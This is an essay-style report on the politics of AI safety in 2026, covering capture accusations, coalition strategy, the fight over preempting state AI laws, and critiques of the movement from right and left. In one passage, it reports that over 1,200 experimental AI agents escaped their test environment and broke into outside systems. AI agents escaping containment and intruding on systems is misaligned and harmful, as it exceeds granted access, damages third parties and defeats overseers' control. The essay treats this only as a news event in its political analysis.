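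The accusation that alarm about AI is entirely a commercial trick is the easiest to answer. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before there was an industry. He adds that experts with nothing to gain are just as worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more.

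That is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, and Alexander is entitled to call the cruder theories false. It is a weaker answer to Sacks, because a person who sincerely fears AI can still write a bill that suits his own company, and may find it easier to believe in that bill than in another. Whether this has happened depends on the details of the rules. The waiting period would most restrict the company with the strongest model, lately Anthropic, and would not affect a small start-up, but it would also restrict a rival that was about to overtake. A company trying to rig the rules would probably support duties it already meets and resist those it doesn't, so accusations from opposite sides can look contradictory. Sacks thinks that Anthropic wants too much regulation, while the Center for AI Safety accuses it of lobbying to weaken safety bills, and both could have noticed the same self-interest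 in different clauses.

But nobody has yet shown capture here by the standard Carpenter and Moss set for regulators, because Amodei's plan is still a proposal and has not changed any policy.

A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026 is better evidence of whether safety advocates follow the company. It was a version of the proposed federal Frontier Act, stronger in some places and weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law. The override had an obvious commercial appeal, since companies generally prefer one national rule to fifty different ones. Mowshowitz, who wants AI regulated and thinks better of Anthropic than of its rivals, judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

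## Can AI safety join political coalitions without being absorbed by them?

Safety advocates who want laws that AI companies dislike need allies with votes, members or money. Many groups already say they want "AI safety", but they mean different things by it.

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* traces how the meaning of "AI safety" widened. Around 2014 it referred to researchers' fear that an advanced AI would develop aims hostile to humanity. Then police forces, lenders and employers began using AI, and ethicists warned that people could lose their jobs or their freedom because of biased programs. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, "safety" also covered lies, hate speech and advice on making weapons, and companies added filters, known as guardrails, to stop their products from producing them.

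Guardrails made the phrase "AI safety" partisan. In early 2024 Google's image generator, which the company had adjusted to show a wider range of people, produced pictures of Black founding fathers. Many on the right concluded that "safety" meant left-wing censorship. Elon Musk presented removing guardrails as a kind of safety, since AI "should not be taught to lie". By mid-2024 both sides said they wanted AI safety, but each thought the other's version was dangerous.

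Governments also bundled different meanings of "AI safety" together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, but it also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Donald Trump revoked all of it, including the reporting rule, on his first day back in office. Britain separated the meanings in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

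### What the possible allies want

Unions want to protect their members' jobs and limit what employers can do with AI. People who live near planned data centres object to the noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Either group could slow AI companies down. But a union can settle for a contract that protects jobs, and residents can settle for moving the data centre to another county, neither of which would make an advanced model easier to control.

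Senator Bernie Sanders has taken more interest in the risk of human extinction from AI than most of his allies on the American left. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article argues that preventing superintelligence, put plainly, requires the kind of campaign against unaccountable billionaires that Sanders has long waged. The two aims overlap, but a government that took the AI companies away from the billionaires could still build the same dangerous system itself.

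Religious and national conservatives instead accuse technology companies of suppressing conservative opinions, addicting children and planning to remake human beings, which some Christians regard as an affront to God. Some safety advocates say they and these conservatives need to agree only that nobody should build superhuman AI. Others doubt that nationalists who want to leave the United Nations would support a treaty with China, which a lasting halt would require. They also suspect that some of these conservatives would lose interest if chatbots started taking their side.

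A fourth group wants the United States to outcompete China. Like many safety advocates, its members support limits on selling advanced chips to China and better security at AI laboratories. They disagree with those advocates about speed, because a pause would put America's lead at risk. Officials who think this way can act much faster than campaigners. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Trump administration, concerned about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Fable 5, used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreigners from it. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. No protest has done anything similar, but officials who can impose a restriction on their own authority can also lift it.

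### A coalition held together by a word

In a 2023 essay on "consciousness", the AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for a coalition held together by a word that its members understand differently. He had asked about 30 people what they meant by "consciousness" and got many different answers. They could all agree that consciousness was important, and none of them had much reason to ask what the others meant. "AI safety" can work the same way. A parent worried about chatbots, an actor worried about digital copies and a researcher worried about extinction can all sign a petition for it.

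Supporters' different ideas of AI safety become apparent when someone drafts a law. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters want politicians to act on AI safety. Of these, 30 mean protecting children, 25 mean protecting jobs and 15 mean preventing extinction. A politician who passes a child safety law pleases the largest group and can tell the other 40 that he has acted on AI safety. The 15 voters worried about extinction helped create the majority, but the law does nothing to address their concern. As Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, many policies would satisfy people who want AI regulated without doing much about the dangers that safety advocates fear.

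Allies' beliefs about AI matter more when the demands are radical. An advocate who wants an international halt to frontier AI development needs governments to believe that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control such systems. Even a large group of allies will support milder laws if they are thinking of today's chatbots. For someone who wants only audits and incident reports, a vaguer agreement might be enough.

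A coalition can avoid the problem by agreeing on a specific demand instead of a shared word. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of the ban included safety groups, unions, child safety campaigners and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. They had little in common, but they all wanted senators to delete the same provision.

### Narrow cause or broad movement?

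*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, the July 2026 essay that warns against "hobby politics", proposes three rules. Safety organisations should not endorse candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, and should take no official positions on other subjects. The more public a person's safety job, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves. And the movement should cultivate champions on both the left and the right, because appeals to universal values won't produce them.

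Leicht doubts that a mass movement could stay focused on AI safety. A small group of experts can change its demands when the technology changes, but thousands of supporters may see new demands as a betrayal. He points out that a movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Campaigners for road safety could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. He therefore expects supporters to drift towards causes with more visible victories, such as jobs, discrimination, the environment or hostility to big companies.

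He also thinks that organising the public could undermine existing support. In his view, the senators rejected the ban on state laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year recruiting protesters, the ban's supporters could have called the opposition astroturf, meaning paid support made to look spontaneous. Leicht prefers narrow organisations that represent a particular group. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by working on laws against sexual images of children.

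Transformer answers that the narrow approach has already been tried and hasn't worked. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, wants advocates to "run full speed ahead" towards parents and people worried about data centres, and to bring up the risk of extinction through those "side roads". Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the campaign group Humans First, expects Congress to pass laws on AI whatever happens. He thinks organised constituencies will shape those laws and that safety advocates who stay away will be left out.

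The poll is weaker evidence than it looks because it ranks people's worries, and somebody can rank extinction last and still want laws to prevent it. But it weakens Leicht's objection that a broad movement would push extinction off the agenda, since extinction can't fall much further among the public's concerns. Extinction may still be a high priority for the experts who write bills, whose influence Leicht wants to protect.

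Sherman's own career offers evidence for both sides. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips circulated of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words. Leicht argues that opponents will blame a movement's worst moments on everyone in the field, and research on protest suggests that radicals help moderates only if the public can tell them apart. However, the centre separated itself from Sherman within days, which a loose movement could not do because nobody in it could dismiss him.

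Leicht and McCoy agree more than they seem to. Both want safety advocates to work with people who care about jobs and children, but they disagree about whether everyone should belong to one movement. If a union and a safety group are separate organisations, either can leave the coalition when their interests diverge. In a single movement, members who lose an argument over its direction have to give up the name, the mailing list and the money.

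Some commenters on the July essay rejected its even-handedness and argued for an open alliance with the left. One wrote that safety-minded people were "allergic to the left" and so lacked its suspicion of profit, which led them to take jobs at AI companies and help start the race. The commenter thought they would have done more good by opposing AI from outside. Someone replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes it an odd ally for people who fear that AI will work too well. The commenter named two left-wing writers who had described AI destroying humanity, but another reader thought those passages were just rhetoric in complaints about culture.

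The claim about jobs is hard to test, because many people at AI companies were never interested in politics and would probably have gone to work there anyway. An exclusive alliance with one party would also have trouble passing laws, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and neither party is close to having 60 seats. The essay's defender named Republicans who had expressed worries about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis. Few members of the AI risk communities are conservatives, so those politicians will be hard to reach through friends, and following the essay's third rule will therefore take more work than following the other two.

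### Does a second cause cost credibility?

The July essay calls unrelated opinions a "tax" on the movement's credibility but gives no measurements. Researchers have tested similar claims about scientists.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 American adults one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. The versions ranged from a plain statement of a finding to a call for a particular policy. Readers found the scientist about equally credible in five of them, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power. None of the versions changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

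Floyd Zhang (2023) tested the effect of a more partisan act, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and compared them with others who were not told. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less than those who did not, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. They also requested the journal's articles on COVID-19 vaccines more than a third less often when offered them. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the study found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

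So advocacy did little harm when the scientist supported an expected policy in his own field, while an election endorsement did a lot of harm among people on the other side. Neither experiment covers a safety researcher's posts about housing or the Middle East. Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg (2024) came closer by asking Americans to rate invented academics whose Twitter posts ranged from politically neutral to strongly opinionated. They rated the neutral academics highest. The stronger the opinion, the less credible they found the academic, especially if they disagreed.

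These results support the first two of the essay's rules, though the size of the effect outside the experiments is uncertain. Participants judged strangers from a few lines of text. A senator's adviser who has worked with a researcher for years has better evidence, and may not care about the researcher's views on zoning. No experiment has tested AI safety advocates, whose audience may already have opinions about them.

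Silence is also risky, because people can feel deceived when they discover what someone has kept from them. Some of Scott Alexander's readers felt deceived after what seemed to be his private views on race were published. Declining to discuss a subject at work is easier to defend than giving a false impression of one's opinions.

A reader of the essay also compared Richard Stallman, who campaigns for free software, with Greta Thunberg. Stallman posts about dozens of subjects, but the reader had never doubted that he took climate change seriously, because he wrote about it almost daily. The reader had doubts about Thunberg, who seemed to have stopped talking about climate. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that neglecting the first cause may hurt credibility more than adding a second.

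### What polarised climate change

The July essay takes its main warning from the climate movement. In its account, industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent decades and billions presenting climate change as a left-wing hobby. The proposed remedies also happened to resemble things the left already wanted. Activists then took up every other fashionable cause, which persuaded sceptical Republicans that climate action was part of a package they disliked.

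The first two parts of this account fit the history better than the third. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect when he campaigned for president in 1988. In the late 1990s Gallup still found that just under half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. During those years the United States fought over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that would have required the country to cut emissions, while fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks campaigned to cast doubt on the science.

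Large environmental groups spent much of the same period promoting a fairly narrow plan to let companies trade permits to pollute. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, supported a version of it. Democrats introduced the Green New Deal, the best-known attempt to combine climate with jobs, housing and health care, in Congress in 2019, when the parties were already far apart. Activists' other causes probably didn't start the division, though they may have deepened it.

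Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) offer another explanation. They studied decades of American news coverage and found that it gave more prominence to Democratic politicians' support for climate action than to Republican politicians' scepticism. Their results suggest that Republican voters were partly reacting against Democrats. If so, a cause can become partisan because one party's leaders embrace it too visibly, even if it adds no unrelated demands. Sanders would then be a risky champion for AI safety if he were the only one, even if he kept carefully to the subject.

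Evidence on bundling is mixed. Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2020) asked about 2,500 Americans to choose between hypothetical climate plans, and found that adding measures such as affordable housing or a higher minimum wage made the plans more popular. When pollsters described the Green New Deal to voters in December 2018, almost two-thirds of Republicans supported it. Conservative media then attacked it heavily, and by April 2019 fewer than half of Republicans supported it. Survey experiments measure a package's popularity when nobody is campaigning against it, and that popularity may not last once opponents do.

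AI safety already has organised opponents. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has raised more than $75 million. Such opponents will try to make the subject partisan whether or not safety advocates give them material to use, but they may not succeed. A commenter on the July essay noted that nearly half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support action on climate change.

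### The choice over state laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) put it at 269 pages. The draft would preempt, or override, state laws for three years, so AI safety groups had to choose between a federal law they had long wanted and state laws their allies wanted to keep.

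The draft would have required the leading AI companies to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. It would have given a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

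Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a prominent advocacy group in Washington, began campaigning before it saw the draft bill. Trahan had already said she was working on a bill to override state laws. On the Monday before the draft appeared, the group launched advertisements in her district about children and civil rights, as MacKenzie announced in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. Its partners included Encode, the consumer group Public Citizen and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible.

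Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, treats this in *The Flood* as a case of coalition loyalty. He says the advertisements didn't mention the draft's safety merits, and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks ARI and its partners decided to wait for a better deal, which they expected to get as the public came to care more about AI. He thinks they had also committed themselves to the broad alliance that defeated the ban on state laws in 2025, most of which would never trade state laws for rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht calls neither decision unreasonable, but worries that safety advocates will end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

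ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft bill to preempt state AI laws would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. He argued that states had protected people for two decades while Congress stalled (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). More than 200 state lawmakers from both parties and 42 states also opposed preemption (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*).

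More than 130 organisations, including large unions, environmental groups, parents' groups and songwriters' associations, signed a letter against the draft, published as Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The letter conceded that the safety provisions were worthwhile but said Congress could pass them separately. Supporters of the draft said states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, just not how they develop it. The letter's main argument, in response, was that a company makes a model refuse to help with a bioweapon mostly by training it, and training is development. A company could therefore challenge almost any rule about a model's behaviour, and a state with a small budget might give up before the case reached court.

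That argument applies to extinction risk as much as to songwriting. The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. Mollenkamp reported that it praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but still opposed the override. ARI and Encode did not sign.

Bullock is the best evidence that a safety advocate could oppose the draft independently of unions. He is a lawyer who works on catastrophic risks, and he called it the best federal framework for AI safety anyone had proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. When Congress has overridden state laws, courts have looked at what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. The Supreme Court, for example, struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, the draft could have overridden state laws on child abuse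 images and perhaps some on chatbots for children. Bullock worried even more that it could block stricter state safety laws that might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI will be more dangerous.

Outsiders cannot easily tell his kind of opposition from the kind Leicht describes, because a group could publish the same statement in both cases. Suppose a safety group values the new federal rules at 6 points and the state laws it would lose, including future ones, at 7. It should oppose the bill even if it has no allies. If it values the state laws at only 5, it should support the bill. If it opposes the bill anyway to stay loyal to the unions, the alliance has changed its position.

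Staying loyal to the alliance might still be worthwhile. The alliance had won in 2025, and a safety group that abandoned it in 2026 could expect less help the next time. Leicht himself thinks the draft was very unlikely to pass, so opposing it probably sacrificed little in safety rules. He is more concerned about the next politician, who might care about AI risk but disagree with unions about the economy, and who has now seen what happened to Trahan.

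The sponsors' second attempt, a shorter bill called the FRONTIER Act, offers a partial test. They introduced it in July, and Anthropic later tried to rewrite it. They meant it to override only state rules on catastrophic risk. Bullock had predicted that most of the AI safety community would support or accept such an exchange. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the changes but listed several remaining problems. State laws would lapse at once, while the new system of private auditors would take years to set up. The override had no end date, whereas the June draft had limited it to three years. The bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, and it let companies decide whether to release a high-risk model.

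One of Carson's objections was that a loosely worded override might affect patients and consumers. The others would make sense to someone who cared only about catastrophe. If ARI had been acting mainly for its allies, it would probably have said less about auditors and whistleblowers once the threat to its allies' laws had shrunk. It might also have been bargaining for a still better bill, which would fit Leicht's account of the strategy. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, gave that strategy some support. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, he credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill, though he didn't say whether the advertisements had helped.

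ARI's stated purpose is the public interest in emerging technologies, so a campaign about children fits its mission. A group that raised money only to prevent extinction would have found it harder to justify the candlelight vigil to its donors. Such a group would be absorbed if, out of loyalty to its allies, it rejected a bill that it thought would reduce the risk of extinction in order to protect their laws, and had never told its supporters that it was defending those laws. Nobody has shown that a safety group did this in 2026.

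## Who says AI safety is already a front, and how good is the evidence?

Safety advocates who join a coalition risk ending up serving their allies. Some critics think AI safety already serves somebody else, but they disagree about whom, variously naming the American left, Anthropic, a group of utopians and the technology right. Such accusations had mostly appeared in magazines and online posts until September 2026, when they reached the White House.

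### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) quotes his warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. By 25 September Coxon's posts had 173 million views, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

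Dario Amodei then published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him in endorsing ways to control the speed of AI development. More researchers left their jobs, including Bilal Chughtai, who resigned from Google DeepMind, saying that humanity might be running out of time.

The Trump administration answered within a week of Coxon's announcement. On 14 September the president told Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its research chief, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, adds that David Sacks grouped organisations linked to effective altruism into a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to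 Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, officials feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown would bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares.

The accusations began before Coxon's resignation. In July, Curtis (2026) told conservative readers in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* that the left was behind a protest movement they might have thought was conservative.

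### Three accusations from the right

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US military. His essay for The Free Press, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". Sankar argues that effective altruists give no special weight to their own country, their species or people alive today, so Americans have no reason to expect loyalty from them. He says their money and ideas influence both the companies that build AI and the groups that want to govern it. He also says they believe they can foresee a catastrophe that others can't, and so feel entitled to decide who may use the technology. He compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small party that claimed special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply.

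Some of this is right, because the movement has put people close to power in ways few voters would know about. The best example comes from *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch by Müller and Spielkamp, critics with quite different politics. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

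The comparison with Lenin fails because the Communist cadres that Selznick studied took orders, whereas people shaped by effective altruism work at Anthropic, criticise it in public and sign statements calling it unsafe. They also ask elected governments to pass laws, and those governments can refuse. Without that comparison, Sankar's essay is a fair complaint about unelected influence, and it would apply equally to a company that gets part of its revenue from Pentagon contracts.

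The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against internet censorship, makes a narrower complaint in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It argues that people who used to police speech on social media are moving into AI. It describes a loop in which companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power. The danger is that whoever defines a "safe" answer could shape what millions of people read when they ask chatbots about politics, without leaving a deleted post for anyone to notice.

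The foundation's main example is Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who in 2021 sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning or restoring Donald Trump's account. These included delaying his posts for seven days and making people watch instructional material and answer questions about it before they could read prohibited content. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Ovadya made the Facebook proposals openly, though anyone who values free speech could reasonably dislike them. He is also only one person, and the stated purpose of the programme he advised was to take such decisions away from experts.

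The case against METR, the evaluation group, is weaker. The foundation objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. METR measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers can control them, and a view on immigration has no obvious bearing on that work. RAND's federal funding is also weak evidence of hostility to the current administration. The charge would have real support if METR marked a model down for its political opinions, or if a law required evaluators to do so.

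*INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, makes the most detailed case that AI safety is already a front. It alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic is the second-largest source of Lieu's campaign money and the largest source of Obernolte's. On 28 July some 1,300 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode helped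 organise it.

Wang then traces Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism. Page Hedley has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. He later became a director of Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Steven Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group financed mainly by Anthropic.

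The links are mostly real, but some are weak evidence. The Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, so its gift to Longview came before Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025. Wang counts Adler's previous employer as another link, but that was the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. Obernolte had published a draft bill with similar safety rules in June, before anyone outside knew of the break-in. The letter itself named the two nonprofits that had supported it.

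Wang establishes that people with ties to effective altruism helped organise a petition and were ready to use a frightening event, as campaigners of every kind do. Arranging the event or telling Coxon when to resign would be much more serious, but these ties don't show that they did either. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show whether he discussed his plans with anyone.

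### The accusation from the left

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI bias, and Émile Torres set out the main accusation from the left in a 2024 paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are futurist movements that hoped to overcome human limits through technology, build superhuman AI or spread through space.

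Gebru and Torres see these movements as continuing the eugenics project of improving the human stock. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They argue that the movements share the goal of a future in which enhanced or digital people fill the universe. If that future could hold trillions of happy lives, extinction becomes the worst thing that could happen, and problems that hurt people without threatening humanity's survival look small. On this view, the people racing to build superhuman AI and the people terrified of it belong to one programme. Both are said to treat its arrival as the most important event in history, and to draw money and attention away from the problems of biased software, badly paid data workers and environmental harm. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems for specific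 tasks instead, because they think nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

The thesis explains why people who feared AI founded companies to build it, which the accusations from the right leave unexplained. Its history is also partly sound. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic" pressures among possible threats to humanity, though he expected genetic technology to make the problem moot. In 2023, a racist message he had sent to a futurist mailing list came to light.

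Torres has since argued this more forcefully. In September 2026 Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists, although neither he nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as one, according to Scribner. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, applied the thesis to that autumn's warnings, arguing that they conceal reactionary aims. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, made a related complaint about investors, noting that SpaceX had sold shares to the public partly on the promise of superhuman AI and asking why anyone would bet the economy on "cult-like beliefs".

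In 2023, James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called an early version of the thesis a conspiracy theory that lumps together people with opposed politics. They said that hopes of improving human life through technology have a long history on the left. In a 2024 essay for Asterisk, Ozy Brennan objected that people in the supposed bundle of movements share friends and history but disagree about a great deal. Hughes and Brennan both belong to movements in that bundle.

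Their objection about disagreement is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, and Musk has built a company to develop it. A theory that covers both men can describe where their ideas came from but can't predict which of them will support a given law. The claim of descent is also too simple, because Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener reached the same worry without needing Huxley's movement. Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose faster than people can intervene.

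Müller and Spielkamp make a better argument because it doesn't depend on ancestry. They take long-term risks seriously, including risks from very powerful AI. But they object to multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because the product outweighs any concern about the present, including violations of human rights. The 1 per cent is only somebody's opinion, though it looks like a measurement. They add that lost rights could weaken democracy, which could lead to a failure to cooperate and then to disaster, and that this path gets less attention because it is harder to model.

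The point about opinions holds, but the one about future people matters less than it used to, because many of those who gave warnings in 2026 expected trouble within ten years. A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Müller and Spielkamp also say that fear of extinction suits companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. This was more plausible when safety meant research grants than after it came to mean laws that could stop a training run.

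### Ngo's criticism from inside

Richard Ngo, who supported the cause and was then working at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He meant that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members want the power for. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, recruits students and keeps some research secret. All advocacy groups do some of this, but Ngo thought the AI safety community did more than most because its members reason about consequences, feel that time is short and focus on elites.

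He said that such people need not be selfish or even mistaken, but outsiders can't inspect their motives, so they look at who is gaining power and push back. He also described a trap in which people who think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome try to control others, the others resist, and the first group becomes more anxious and tries to take more control. He advised such people to inform the public, prevent any concentration of power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already agree.

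Most of what Sankar and Wang complained about two years later is on Ngo's list. One later reviewer of the post nevertheless scored it zero, arguing that in the United States any subject that becomes prominent will divide the parties, however politely its advocates behave. Events in September 2026 lend the reviewer some support. Coxon's resignation was an attempt to inform the public, which Ngo recommends, and it set off the attacks. But the attackers drew on the older habits, such as the grants and the placements in government.

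### What each kind of evidence can prove

People who call AI safety a front cite evidence of shared funding, shared members, coordination and concealment. They often treat shared funding and members as if these proved coordination and concealment.

Shared funding is the easiest evidence to find. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Such backing proves a conflict of interest that readers should know about when these groups comment on Anthropic, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom.

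Shared members prove even less in a small field. If two people have each worked for, taken money from or spoken at five organisations picked at random from a field of 50, the chance that they share at least one is about 42 per cent. If each has ties to eight, the chance is about 78 per cent. Real careers cluster around a few large employers and donors, so the true figures would be higher.

The same method would also implicate the accusers. Peter Thiel co-founded both Palantir, where Sankar works, and the Stanford Review, and he donated to MIRI. An investigator could use these links to draw a network in which Thiel directs both the warnings about AI and the attacks on them.

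Establishing coordination requires evidence such as messages, shared drafts or payments that predate an event. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a break-in by 1,200 AI agents would prompt many people to speak at once without anyone arranging it. Coordination can also be open, as with a petition that names its organisers.

Concealment matters most because a front organisation needs it, and the AI risk communities have a record of it. Effective altruists advised one another to talk about poverty in public while caring more about AI, and Anthropic made some departing staff sign secret agreements not to criticise it. Torres says that the charity Effective Ventures bought a mansion near Oxford for $18.5 million, and that most members learned of it only because Torres wrote about it online. Torres also says that leaders of the movement praised Bankman-Fried for living modestly while he lived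 in a $35 million penthouse.

These episodes damage the movement's claim to candour, but in the first, which concerns its aims, effective altruists hid their concern about AI behind other causes. That is the reverse of what the accusers allege. To show that AI safety is a front, they would need evidence of people hiding another cause behind AI, such as private messages in which a safety group treats extinction as a pretext for censorship or for protecting Anthropic's market. The evidence described here includes nothing of that kind.

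### When an idea's origin matters

Whether an advanced AI could escape human control depends on how such systems work, not on what the first people to worry about it believed. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, yet researchers now use their methods to measure racial discrimination. The motives of people who warn about AI don't settle the question either. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have backed a slowdown for selfish reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger on that account could be catastrophic.

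A claim's origins do matter when we have to take somebody's word for it. The claim that AI agents broke into Hugging Face needs little trust, because both companies confirmed it and investigators could examine the records. Outsiders have no record against which to check an estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so it is reasonable to ask how the person arrived at it. If a hundred people formed their estimates by reading the same essays and talking to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who had worked separately.

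Duncan, a software engineer, makes the most sensible use of this point. He recounts the rationalist community's history, including its abusive groups and its interest in race and autocracy, and argues that this history matters now because people from the community are asking the public to trust them about AI. That is a good reason to want outside checks on their work, though the history doesn't show whether a particular test result is correct.

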